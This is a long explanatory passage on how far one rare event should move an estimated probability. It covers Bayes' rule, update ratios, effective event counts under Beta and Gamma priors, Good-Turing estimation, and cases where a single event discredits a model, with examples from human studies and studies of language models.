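# How far one rare event should move an estimated probability, and how learned systems overreact

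## What does it mean to overreact to one rare event?

Overreacting to an event means moving an estimated probability further than the event justifies as evidence. The problem arises wherever someone has to estimate the probability of a rare event, such as a plane crash, a bank failure or a serious software fault, and then one happens.

Suppose a model monitors an industrial system and estimates each day the chance that the system will fail. The estimate stays at 1 in 1,000 for a long time, then jumps to 1 in 20 after one dramatic failure. This fiftyfold increase may be an overreaction, but we can't tell from the two numbers alone. Depending on the background information, a careful statistician would make the same jump or barely change the estimate.

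### Rates, odds and evidence

The base rate of an event is how often it happens per trial or per unit of time in a stated class of cases, such as one failure per 1,000 days of operation. Statisticians call this class the reference class, and a single case nearly always belongs to several. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 attendees, of whom 10 paid and the rest sneaked in. Ten of the attendees are boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on all attendees, 10% based on scouts and 33% based on Canadians, and no other attendee is a Canadian scout.

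The monitored system raises the same difficulty. Its failure belongs to the records of that machine, all machines of the same make, and all machines running the same software, and those records have different base rates. Training a model does not avoid this because, as Roth and Tolbert put it, training amounts to finding such groupings automatically. Treating probabilities as personal degrees of belief does not avoid it either. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this subjectivist interpretation has its own version of the problem.

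A forecaster's prior is the probability it assigns before taking in a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. Someone might give a machine a 1% chance of having a hidden defect (the prior), then hear a strange noise and raise it to 9% (the posterior). Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If defective machines make the noise on 50% of days and machines without the defect make it on 5%, the ratio is 10. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, which is a probability of about 9%.

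Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), using natural logarithms. They are zero for an even chance, −6.91 for 1 in 1,000, and −2.94 for 1 in 20. Each independent piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds. The monitor's estimate therefore moved by 3.96, the shift that evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 53 would produce.

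When the base rate is itself an estimate, the figure of 1 in 1,000 summarises a range of rates that the system might have. A failure makes the higher rates more probable, and how far the estimate should rise depends on how wide the range was.

### Scoring forecasts, and learning from them

A forecaster is calibrated when events it gives probability p happen in a share p of cases. In the example from *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), it snows on 90% of the days with a 90% forecast of snow. Calibration is a weak test by itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about which cardinals are more likely to be elected. Another forecaster, who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the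 eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest, is clearly more useful but worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners was elected rather than one in ten.

Scoring rules measure the difference. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. On the day of the failure, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 gets a Brier score of 0.998 and a logarithmic score of 6.91, while a forecast of 1 in 20 gets 0.90 and 3.00. Summed over the hundred cardinals, the logarithmic score is 5.6 for the flat forecast and 3.2 for the discerning one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that people trust these two rules because both are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster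 gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it really holds.

The Brier score can hide overestimates of rare events. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a standing forecast of 1 in 20 raises the expected daily Brier penalty from 0.0010 to 0.0034, a difference that disappears in any average that also contains coin-flip questions. Paleka and colleagues consider a set of 50 even-chance questions and 50 questions with a 5% base rate. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare half and no skill on the rest averages about 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare half and a modest improvement on the coin flips averages about 0.1, a better score because lower is better. The logarithmic score penalizes the 1 in 20 forecast more heavily, with the expected daily penalty rising from 0.008 to 0.054.

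Many forecasting systems also use scores to set their probabilities. A learned estimator is any rule or model that sets its probabilities from data, from a running average to a neural network. A common way to fit one is to choose the parameters that give the lowest average score on past cases. With the logarithmic score, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, this is the classical method of maximum likelihood. An estimator with one adjustable number, fitted to a record of 1,000 days with one failure, will give a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 under either score.

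A language model is also a learned estimator, a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. An event can affect its estimates through training or through a prompt. Training on reports of the event changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so an overreaction can affect its answers to everyone until someone retrains it. Mentioning the event in a prompt changes only the answer to that prompt, so an overreaction ends when the prompt is removed. Paleka and colleagues point out that most providers do not change a model's weights after release. They also give an example of prompting: Anthropic's Claude, with a knowledge cutoff of November 2024, reportedly received the news of the January 2025 presidential inauguration through the standing instructions that precede every conversation.

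### The update ratio

The update ratio is the change in a forecaster's log-odds divided by the change given by Bayes' rule. The forecaster overreacts if the ratio is above one and underreacts if it is below one.

Suppose that, given the monitor's prior, one failure should have doubled the estimate to 1 in 500. The required change is 0.69 and the actual change was 3.96, so the ratio is 5.7. Under a different prior that required a rise to 1 in 10, the same change would have a ratio of 0.84, a mild underreaction. Revisions that are too small are harder to spot. For example, an estimate that rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900 when it should have doubled has a ratio of 0.15.

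Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, estimated this quantity, as a weight on the log-likelihood ratio, for 500 people. A computer picked one of two decks of cards with equal chance and showed one card from it. The participants knew the make-up of both decks and stated the chance that each was the one in use. They moved too far on weak clues and too little on strong ones, and the switch came at cards that should have moved them from 50% to 64%. By the fitted curve, the ratio falls from a little over 2 at the weakest clues, which participants treated as about twice as strong as they were, to about 0.7 at the strongest. So the same person can overreact and underreact in one sitting, and a single average would hide both. These participants started from even odds, which is far from 1 in 1,000.

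The same measurement works on language models. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured the relative probability a model gave to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for social observers. They calculated the required change from how probable the same model made that remark after each author's name. Across thousands of such comparisons, the slope of actual against required change, in effect an average update ratio, was between 0.30 and 0.48 in the ten models they tabulate. In the better models the two changes correlated at about 0.74, so the updates tended to follow the evidence but were on average less than half the required size. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope, so the true shortfall could be smaller. The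 models had at most 15 billion parameters and no training beyond the initial training on text, so the result is a poor guide to the systems people use in 2026.

### Proportionate or accurate

Imran and colleagues judged each model by its own probabilities, that is, by whether its revision was proportionate to its prior. A forecaster can meet this standard without being accurate about the world, and vice versa.

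If a monitor's prior probability of failure is 1 in a million and one failure warrants doubling it, moving the estimate to 1 in 500,000 gives an update ratio of exactly one. But if the machine really fails one day in a hundred, that estimate is still 5,000 times too low. The earlier jump from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 had a ratio of 5.7. If the machine really fails one day in twenty, that overreaction produced the correct estimate, because the excessive update happened to cancel the error in the prior.

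Bayes' rule does not prevent the first kind of failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, roughly any whose probabilities fit together by the ordinary rules. Other Bayesians want further constraints but disagree about which ones. Fixing a bad prior takes more data or a better reference class, while fixing a bad update takes a change to the learning rule.

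The internal test can also be easy to pass. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude reported with those implied by their stated priors and likelihoods, and finds that they match about as well as people's do. However, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, which happens when a respondent assigns the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. An infinite ratio forces the posterior to certainty from any prior above zero, so agreement in these cases shows very little, and it does not show whether the stated likelihoods were sensible.

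### Vividness and evidence

A dramatic failure arrives with detail: smoke, footage, the name of an injured worker. Every particular may be improbable, but improbability is not what moves a Bayesian estimate. A detail that is equally likely whether the machine fails often or seldom has a likelihood ratio of one, whose logarithm is zero, and it should add nothing. (Some details do carry evidence. A cracked part that every machine in the fleet shares is one.)

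Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, tested how people respond to empty details. Participants had to work out which of two suspects was behind a series of thefts. Some clues named a suspect, while the empty ones described the investigation in ways that were equally likely whoever was guilty. A second group read the same story with a plain "no new information" message in place of the empty clues, and a third saw the same statistics presented as coloured balls from an urn. The update ratio is undefined here because the required change is zero, so the results are reported as the size of the movement. After an empty signal, stated probabilities moved by an average of 0.142 in the story, 0.103 with the urn and 0.051 with the plain message.

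Much of that movement was a return to exactly 50%, which discarded the evidence from earlier clues. The empty details did not make either suspect look guiltier. But a similar move toward 50% would greatly raise a probability that should be near 1 in 1,000. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment did not involve rare events.

People also overreact when they count repeated reports of one event as separate evidence. Suppose a report of a failure has a likelihood ratio of 3 and ten outlets carry the same report. Someone who treats the ten as independent multiplies ten 3s together and gets about 59,000, when the right figure is still 3. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a system in which a language model supplies the likelihoods, notes that simple multiplication counts the same evidence more than once when observations are dependent. News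 outlets make the problem worse through what they choose to repeat. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* points out that even freakish events keep happening in a world of eight billion people, and an incident that a reader has seen reported dozens of times may have happened only once.

### Belief and response

A severe event can change what should be done about a risk without changing the estimate of how often it happens. Suppose the engineers had assumed that a failure would cost $10,000. At a probability of 1 in 1,000 a day, the expected loss is $10 a day, so a safeguard that costs $200 a day isn't worth buying. Then a failure costs $1 million. At the same probability, the expected loss is now $1,000 a day, and the safeguard is worth buying if it prevents most failures. The people hurt by the failure need help whether or not it happens again.

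Behaviour alone therefore doesn't reveal a person's estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is very confident of something but refuses a cheap bet on it because betting makes them anxious. Likewise, an operator who shuts the plant for a week after the failure may still think that failures happen once in 1,000 days. If the engineers want more caution after an accident, they can lower the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. Inflating the probability instead would also distort the spare-parts budget, the insurance premium and anything else that relies on the number.

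## How far should one event move an estimated base rate?

One event should move an estimated base rate a long way if the forecaster was unsure of the rate beforehand, and hardly at all if the forecaster was sure. How small the rate is does not affect the proportional change. Both points follow from a short calculation.

### One event in one trial

Suppose a machine fails on either 1 day in 2,000 or 3 days in 2,000, and the engineers think the two rates equally likely. Their estimate for tomorrow is the average, 1 in 1,000. Then the machine fails. The failure was three times as probable under the higher rate, so the odds on that rate go from 1:1 to 3:1. The new estimate is a quarter of 1 in 2,000 plus three quarters of 3 in 2,000, or 1.25 in 1,000, which is 25% higher than before the failure.

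The same steps work for any prior. Let p be the unknown rate, m the mean of the prior over p, and v its variance. An event in one trial has probability p, so Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each possible rate by p, then divides by m so that the weights again add up to one. The new mean is therefore the average of p², divided by m. Since variance is the average square minus the squared average, the average of p² is m² + v, and the new mean is

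m + v/m.

The event multiplies the estimate by 1 + v/m². The term v/m² is the square of the relative spread, which is the prior's standard deviation divided by its mean. In the example, the standard deviation is 1 in 2,000, half the mean, so v/m² is 0.25.

Rates of 1 in 2 million and 3 in 2 million would also give a rise of 25%. An event with an estimated probability of 1 in a million doesn't require a larger proportional revision than one at 1 in 1,000, unless the forecaster is less sure of the smaller figure. Forecasters often are, because there is little data on very rare events. Someone who knows the rate exactly, as with a fair roulette wheel, shouldn't change the estimate at all, because it has no spread. The monitor in the earlier example raised its estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. That fiftyfold rise is correct only if the standard deviation was seven times the mean, which gives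 a squared relative spread of 49.

This reasoning assumes that the rate is fixed and that trials are independent once the rate is known. If an event discredits those assumptions, and therefore the model, that is a separate reason for a large revision.

Uncertainty about a base rate affects how far one event should move the estimate, because the same unknown rate governs the next trial. For a one-off question, only the average estimate should matter. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed participants a grid of 100 black and white squares, either for a quarter of a second or for up to 30 seconds. A computer then picked one square and gave a hint about its colour that was right 60% or 80% of the time. People who had only glimpsed the grid were unsure how many squares were white, but this should not have affected their updates about a single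 square. They nevertheless gave their prior less weight than people who had time to count. They were also insensitive to how far the prior lay from 50%, which should have changed the size of their updates. So people respond to their own uncertainty, but not reliably when Bayes' rule requires it.

### The effective event count

Statisticians usually describe an uncertain probability with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a+b). Each trial adds one to a if the event occurs and one to b if it doesn't. This Beta-Bernoulli model treats the prior like a record of a events in a+b trials. When events are rare, the squared relative spread (the variance divided by the squared mean) is very nearly 1/a, so one event multiplies the estimate by about 1 + 1/a.

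For events that arrive in continuous time, the usual choice is the Gamma-Poisson model. Its prior over the unknown event rate is a gamma distribution with mean a/b, equivalent to having seen a events in b units of exposure. The squared relative spread is exactly 1/a, and a is called the effective event count. For priors of other shapes, the effective event count is m²/v. If the prior is equivalent to one event, the next event doubles the estimated rate. If it is equivalent to ten, the estimate rises by 10%. The monitor's fiftyfold jump requires a prior equivalent to about a fiftieth of an event.

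Suppose 1,000 trials pass without an event, and then one occurs on the next trial. A forecaster with no other information needs a default prior. Laplace's rule of succession starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and estimates the probability as (events + 1)/(trials + 2). A common alternative is Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½). *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) proposes Beta(⅓, ⅓), because it leaves the true rate about equally likely to be above or below the observed frequency. The raw frequency uses no prior.

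| Method | After 1,000 trials without an event | After an event on trial 1,001 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 502 | 2 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 668 | 3 |
| Kerman | 1 in 3,002 | 1 in 751 | 4 |
| Raw frequency | 0 | 1 in 1,001 | infinite |

The methods with the largest relative increases after the event give the lowest final estimates. The raw frequency rises from zero, an infinite relative increase, but is still the smallest estimate in the table. Laplace's rule gives the smallest relative increase and the largest estimate. A large relative increase may only mean that the earlier estimate was too low, as zero certainly was.

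With 50 earlier events on record, the choice of estimator hardly matters. One more event raises Laplace's count from 51 to 52, Jeffreys' from 50.5 to 51.5 and the raw count from 50 to 51, so each estimate rises by about 2%.

Kerman shows that the number of events matters here, not the number of trials. After one event in any very long record, the uniform prior gives a probability of about 74% that the true rate is above the observed frequency. The range of plausible rates is also wide. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook uses Jeffreys' prior to calculate a 95% interval of roughly 0.1/N to 4.7/N after a first event in N trials. For the record above, that is about 1 in 9,400 to 1 in 210.

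### Time without events

A trial without an event lowers the estimate slightly, by v/(1−m). At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes 999 of these falls to offset the rise from one event. If a forecaster raises the estimate after each event but forgets to lower it in between, the estimate will drift upward even if every rise is the right size.

In the Gamma-Poisson model, one event raises the estimated rate from a/b to (a+1)/b, and a quiet period T then lowers it to (a+1)/(b+T). The estimate returns to a/b when T equals b/a, which is the average wait between events under the old estimate. If a monitor's estimate was 1 failure in 1,000 days, then 1,000 quiet days after a failure should return it to that value, whether the failure doubled the estimate or raised it by 2%.

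However, quiet time doesn't change a. A forecaster who starts with Laplace's prior should double the estimate at the first event, whether it comes after a thousand clean trials or a million. A long clean record lowers the estimate but doesn't reduce the factor by which the next event raises it. This holds for beta and gamma priors, but not for all priors. With the lognormal prior below, quiet time cuts off the high rates that account for most of the spread, so the multiplier falls.

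Counting trials can also mislead, because the estimate depends on how long a trial is. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a trial is a decade, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. If a trial is a year, it gives 52%. The data are the same, but a uniform prior on the yearly probability makes earthquakes much more likely from the start, giving the first quiet decade only a 1 in 11 chance.

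Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on the unit of time by using the Gamma-Poisson model and adding one virtual event to the real ones. After S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T) raised to the power −(S+1). The first real event raises the count from one to two, so it doubles the estimated rate. They warn that the virtual event makes the rule too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

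They also point out that the first event shouldn't count if the record was chosen to begin with it. This can happen when nobody knows how long people had been watching before the earliest known event. Such a record always contains at least one event, so the first one shows only that such events are possible. The same applies when an analyst starts tracking a type of accident because one has just happened, and measures time from that day.

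### When the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude

For many rare events, a forecaster's estimate is something like "one in ten thousand, give or take a factor of ten". A lognormal prior expresses this uncertainty by giving the logarithm of the rate a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). One event then multiplies the mean estimated rate by exp(σ²).

Engineers often state σ through the error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so σ is the error factor's natural logarithm divided by 1.645. With an error factor of 3, σ² is 0.45 and one event raises the mean about 1.6-fold. With an error factor of 10, σ² is 1.96 and the mean rises about sevenfold. The monitor's fiftyfold jump requires an error factor of about 26. That much uncertainty can be reasonable for a new kind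 of machine, but the new mean then depends heavily on the prior's far tail. About 30% of it comes from rates above one failure a day, which the engineers probably never considered when they chose the prior.

Swiss regulations require nuclear plants to use Bayes' rule to combine generic industry data on component failures with their own records. Kasperek's *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* describes how the Leibstadt plant does this. The generic data mostly come as lognormal distributions, which are awkward to update, so engineers often replace each one with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. Kasperek prefers the gamma distribution closest to the whole lognormal curve.

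The choice of gamma matters a great deal for a single early event. With an error factor of 10, the gamma that matches the lognormal's variance carries the weight of 0.16 events, and one event raises its mean sevenfold. The lognormal's mean rises by the same factor, because the m + v/m formula uses only the mean and variance. Kasperek's formula gives a gamma with the weight of about 0.51 events, and one event only triples its mean. Once a plant has some operating time, the rest of the curve also affects the estimate, and Kasperek's gamma tends to be more accurate. In Kasperek's tests on synthetic records, the new method mostly came within 10% of the exact lognormal answer and did better than matching the variance, especially when plant records were thin. Its estimates were too low where the plant's record disagreed sharply with the prior, as happens after a surprising early failure.

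Applied to Leibstadt's whole database, the switch lowered mean failure rates by 2.5% on average and raised the estimated frequency of core damage by 3.7%. Individual components moved much more: 5% of the rates fell by over 60%, and another 5% rose by over 45%. (Part of this came from a change in how Kasperek prepared the generic data.)

### Learning the prior from similar cases

Using generic industry data is one example of a more general method. If many similar systems have records, the variation in their event rates shows how wide the prior for a new system should be.

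Suppose 100 machines have each run for 1,000 days, with 100 failures among them. If all the machines share one rate, chance alone will give some of them no failures and others two or three, and the variance of the counts will be about equal to their mean, which is 1. Any variance beyond that reflects real differences between machines. Dividing the excess by the squared mean gives an estimate of the squared relative spread. If the variance is 2, the excess is 1, and a new machine's first failure should double its estimated rate. If the variance is 1.02, the failure should raise the estimate by only 2%, since the machines are nearly identical and the fleet's record already contains 100 failures. This spread is hard to estimate when failures are rare. With only ten failures across the fleet, the standard error of the squared spread is about 1.4 even if the machines are identical, which is too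 large to distinguish a multiplier of 1 from a multiplier of 2.

Good-Turing estimation takes this idea further without requiring a specified prior. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked it out while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, as Sampson recounts. It estimates how often to expect something that has appeared exactly r times so far. The adjusted count is r+1 times the ratio of the number of things seen r+1 times to the number seen r times. This works because, for something with an expected count of λ, seeing it r+1 times is λ/(r+1) times as probable as seeing it r times. The ratio therefore estimates the average of λ/(r+1) among things seen r times, and multiplying it by r+1 gives an estimate of their average λ.

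Church and Gale, in *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal*, tested the Good-Turing formula on pairs of adjacent words in 1988 Associated Press articles. They split the pairs alternately into two samples of about 22 million words each. In the first sample, 2,053,146 different pairs occurred once and 458,136 occurred twice. The formula gives pairs seen once an adjusted count of 2 × 458,136 / 2,053,146, or 0.446. In the second sample, those pairs occurred 0.448 times on average.

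A pair that had never appeared got an adjusted count of 0.0000128. A single sighting correctly raised that estimate by a factor of about 35,000, to about 0.45. A learned estimator that took the raw count of 1 at face value would still have overreacted by a factor of 2.2.

Each unseen pair was extremely improbable, but there were 160 billion of them, and together they made up about 9% of the second sample. The appearance of some previously unseen pair was therefore weak evidence about anything. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* describes the extreme case, in which every word in a large sample occurs exactly once. The total probability of those words is then almost certainly close to zero, even though they make up the entire sample.

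Two details limit what the Associated Press result shows. Church and Gale chose alternate pairs so that both samples would come from the same process, and they report that splitting the year into halves gave two quite different samples. They also found that treating all unseen pairs alike threw away information. When they also used the frequencies of the individual words, they could distinguish about 1,200 different probabilities among pairs that had never occurred. This is another example of the reference class problem, and here using a finer class produced a measurable gain.

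### Does the prior decide the answer?

An obvious objection is that the forecaster's choice of prior determines whether one event on a clean record doubles the estimate, triples it or raises it 25-fold. "Proportionate" may therefore seem to mean little more than "consistent with my prior". People have long argued about Laplace's rule in particular, and Zabell (1989) follows the debate through to the work of Bruno de Finetti. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains that the rule assumes no frequency is especially likely beforehand. Laplace applied it to the sunrise, where the prior should surely have given extra weight to "always" and "never".

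The objection is right about the multiplier. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. They suppose that a doctor starts from the old agent's average rate of 0.15% and is 95% sure that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. The beta prior they fit to these judgements is equivalent to 0.042 earlier reactions, and after the 167 patients it gives an estimate of 0.022%. If the next patient had a serious reaction, the estimate would rise 25-fold, to 0.53%. But another beta prior, equivalent to about 0.22 reactions, fits the same two judgements equally well, and with it the estimate would rise about 5.5-fold, from 0.07% to 0.39%. So two doctors could agree on the average and the 95% limit but disagree by a factor of more than four about how much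 one reaction should multiply their estimates.

They would disagree much less about the final estimate, 0.53% or 0.39%. The two estimates differed by a factor of three before the event and by a factor of less than one and a half afterwards. The estimates in the table of default priors converged in the same way. The differences become small after a few more events. Sevilla and Erdil forecast the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in Chile before 2030. Based on the three most recent such earthquakes, their preferred prior gave 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76%. Based on the last 14, going back to 1906, their prior gave 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 60%.

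In *Bayes and GAUs*, Leuthäusser (2011) estimated the chance of another major reactor accident after Fukushima, using a prior worth one accident in roughly m reactor-years. Leuthäusser argues that supporters of nuclear power will choose a very large m, so that for them one accident "virtually makes no difference". That's true of the absolute probability, which stays tiny, but not of the proportional change. The prior is worth one event whatever m is, so the first accident roughly doubles the expected rate for supporters and opponents alike. Someone whose expected rate would barely change needs a prior worth many events, and should be able to say what those events were.

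Choosing a "cautious" prior doesn't solve the problem either. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the question when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, so the probability that she had it depended heavily on the test's false-positive rate, and no false positives had yet occurred. A rate of zero would make the disorder certain. The upper 95% bound, 3 in 13,000, seems cautious, but a high estimate of the false-positive rate gives a low estimate of the probability that the baby has the disorder, which is what the family cared about. The bound puts that probability at about 2%, while Winkler and colleagues' own prior, based on what experts knew about the test, gave about 5%.

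Winkler and colleagues recommend building the prior from all the information available and considering the whole posterior distribution instead of a single bound. A forecaster who is unsure of the prior can vary it and see what changes, which is called a sensitivity analysis. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues kept the prior's average at 0.15% and varied its strength from 1 patient to 5,000. The upper 95% limit moved a good deal but never went above 0.4%, while the standard rule that ignores prior information gave 1.8%. For the monitored machine, starting from 1 in 1,000, one failure moves the estimate to 1 in 91 if the prior is worth a tenth of an event, to 1 in 500 if it is worth one, and to 1 in 909 if it is worth ten. If the engineers would do the same thing at 1 in 91 as at 1 in 909, they don't need to agree on the prior. Otherwise, the effective event count is the number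 worth researching, and anyone who defends an estimate of 1 in 20 has to justify a prior worth only a fiftieth of an event.

A hierarchical model automates some of that research. It gives a and b a prior too, instead of fixing them, and estimates them along with each machine's own rate from the records of many similar machines. If those records leave it unclear how much the machines differ, the model averages over the possibilities. The forecaster still has to choose a prior, but this one is about how much machines vary, and every machine in the fleet provides evidence about that. The forecaster also has to decide which machines count as similar. If a fleet mixes two designs, it will look highly variable, and the estimate for a machine will rise sharply after one failure, when separate records for each design might have led to almost no increase.

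## When does one event justify a large revision?

One event justifies a large revision if it shows that the model behind the old estimate was wrong, or that conditions have changed. A forecaster with a sound model of a stable process should usually revise much less.

### The case for small updates

The essayist Scott Alexander argued in 2024 that most dramatic events should barely change anyone's estimates. His examples included the dispute over whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic in any decade is equally likely to be 33% or 10%. Their forecast for the next decade is the average, 21.5%. A pandemic caused by a leak is 3.3 times as probable if the 33% figure is right, so one such pandemic raises the probability of that figure to about 77% and the forecast to about 27.5%. A decade without one lowers the forecast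 to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so in Alexander's view the policy shouldn't depend on how COVID-19 began.

The revision is small because the prior's standard deviation is about half its mean, which by the m + v/m formula gives the prior as much weight as about 3.5 events. Someone who isn't sure that the event happened should revise even less. At even odds that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the forecast should be halfway between the two results, at about 24%.

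Alexander recommends estimating these probabilities in advance. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, analysts could have used the record of smaller attacks to estimate that an enormous one would happen about once in 50 years, and governments could have set their counter-terrorism budgets accordingly. The attack would then have been consistent with the estimate. Alexander also warns that lessons from single cases can contradict each other. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, critics told the effective altruism movement, which had close ties to its founder, to confront suspect chief executives early and insist on strong boards. A year later, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and soon had to take him back, which seemed to support the opposite lesson.

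The same reasoning applies when an event fails to happen. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander considers whether sending Ukraine new kinds of weapons might provoke a Russian nuclear strike. He compares two theories, one in which each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a strike and one in which the chance is zero. If both theories start at 50%, three new weapons without a strike lower the probability of the first only to 48.5%. But if the chance under the first theory were 90% per weapon, the same outcome would lower its probability to 0.1%.

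Alexander allows several exceptions. An event can remind people to revise an estimate they haven't touched for years. It can reveal something missing from the model, such as an organisation that has just taken up terrorism. It can be so improbable under someone's view of the world that it should overturn that view by itself. It can also reveal a lasting trait. For example, a spouse who cheats at the first opportunity will probably cheat again. Finally, a dramatic event can help people coordinate when they already wanted action, even if nobody's estimate changes.

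Some readers replied that most people had never made a careful estimate. A person who had never thought about laboratory leaks, or who assumed that scientists were too careful to allow one, might reasonably make a large revision. Suppose that person gives 10% weight to the 33% theory and 90% to a theory that puts the chance at 0.1% per decade. The forecast starts at 3.4%, and one leak raises it to 32%. These readers can agree with Alexander about Bayes' rule while disagreeing with him about how much people knew beforehand.

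One event can justify a large revision when it exposes a fault in how earlier events were counted. Suppose a shop's nightly stock check shows losses of $200 a day, and the manager then discovers a $500 theft that didn't show up in the check. Other thefts may have gone undetected in the same way, so all the earlier figures are in doubt, and the true losses could be many times higher.

### When the event discredits the model

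A probability calculated from a model is only as reliable as the model, and nobody should be certain that a model is right. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that their model of a machine is wrong. They give the machine a 10% chance of failing this year if the model is wrong and a 1% chance if it is right. Then the machine fails. Beforehand, the probability of a wrong model and a failure was 1% of 10%, or 0.1%, and the probability of a correct model and a failure was 99% of 1%, or 0.99%. The failure therefore raises the chance that the model is wrong from 1% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.99), or about 9%.

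If the model had given the failure a probability of one in a million, the first figure would still be 0.1%, but the second would fall to about 0.0001%. The chance that the model is wrong would then be 99.9%.

In the first case, the chance of another failure next year rises from 1.1% to 1.8%, while in the second it rises a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. But the engineers should never have reported a chance of one in a million, because their own doubts about the model already implied 1 in 1,000. If they did report one in a million and then moved to 10%, their estimate rose 100,000-fold, and a factor of 1,000 in that rise corrects their earlier failure to allow for a faulty model.

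An improbable event discredits a model only if some alternative makes the event more likely. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, notes that a fair die has a 1 in 7,776 chance of landing on six five times running, so this result doesn't prove that a die is loaded. If one die in 10,000 always lands on six, a die that does so five times running has a 44% chance of being one of them. The engineers' 10% chance of failure under a wrong model needs justification too. If that chance were only 1 in 10,000, a failure would leave the model about equally likely to be right or wrong.

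### When the report is probably wrong

Extreme observations can also be mistakes. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. With a margin of error of one percentage point, a measured effect of 2% is very persuasive, but an effect of 50% probably means someone set up the test incorrectly.

The best estimate of the true effect can therefore fall as the reported effect rises. Suppose true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, and sampling noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose also that 1% of tests have a fault that makes them report a random number between −100 and +100. After a reported gain of 2 points, the best estimate of the true gain is 1.6. After a reported gain of 8, it is 5.5. After 10, the estimate drops to 1.1 because the chance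 of a fault has reached 86%. After 50, the estimate is practically zero.

Extreme results become less believable when errors have a fatter tail than true effects, meaning that extreme errors are less rare than extreme effects. Cunningham credits Bruno de Finetti with a simple example of this from 1961. When true effects have the fatter tail, extreme results become more believable. If a drug is associated with a 5% higher rate of birth defects, the difference may only be due to which patients take it. An increase of 500% is probably caused by the drug, because differences between patients rarely have such a large effect.

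Besides bad luck and a wrong model, a false report could also explain the failure that the engineers' model put at one in a million. If the chance of a false report in a year is 1 in 10,000, the probabilities are about 91% for a wrong model, 9% for a false report and 0.1% for bad luck. Checking whether the machine really failed is usually easy, so the engineers should do that before they rebuild the model.

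### A one-off or a lasting change?

A genuine event may be a one-off, or it may be the first sign of a lasting change, which statisticians call a changepoint. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) assign a probability to every possible run length, meaning the time since the last changepoint. They make a separate estimate for each run length, using only the data since that changepoint. Each observation raises the probability of the run lengths whose estimates made it likely. The method also allows for a small chance that a new run has just begun. The forecast averages the estimates for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

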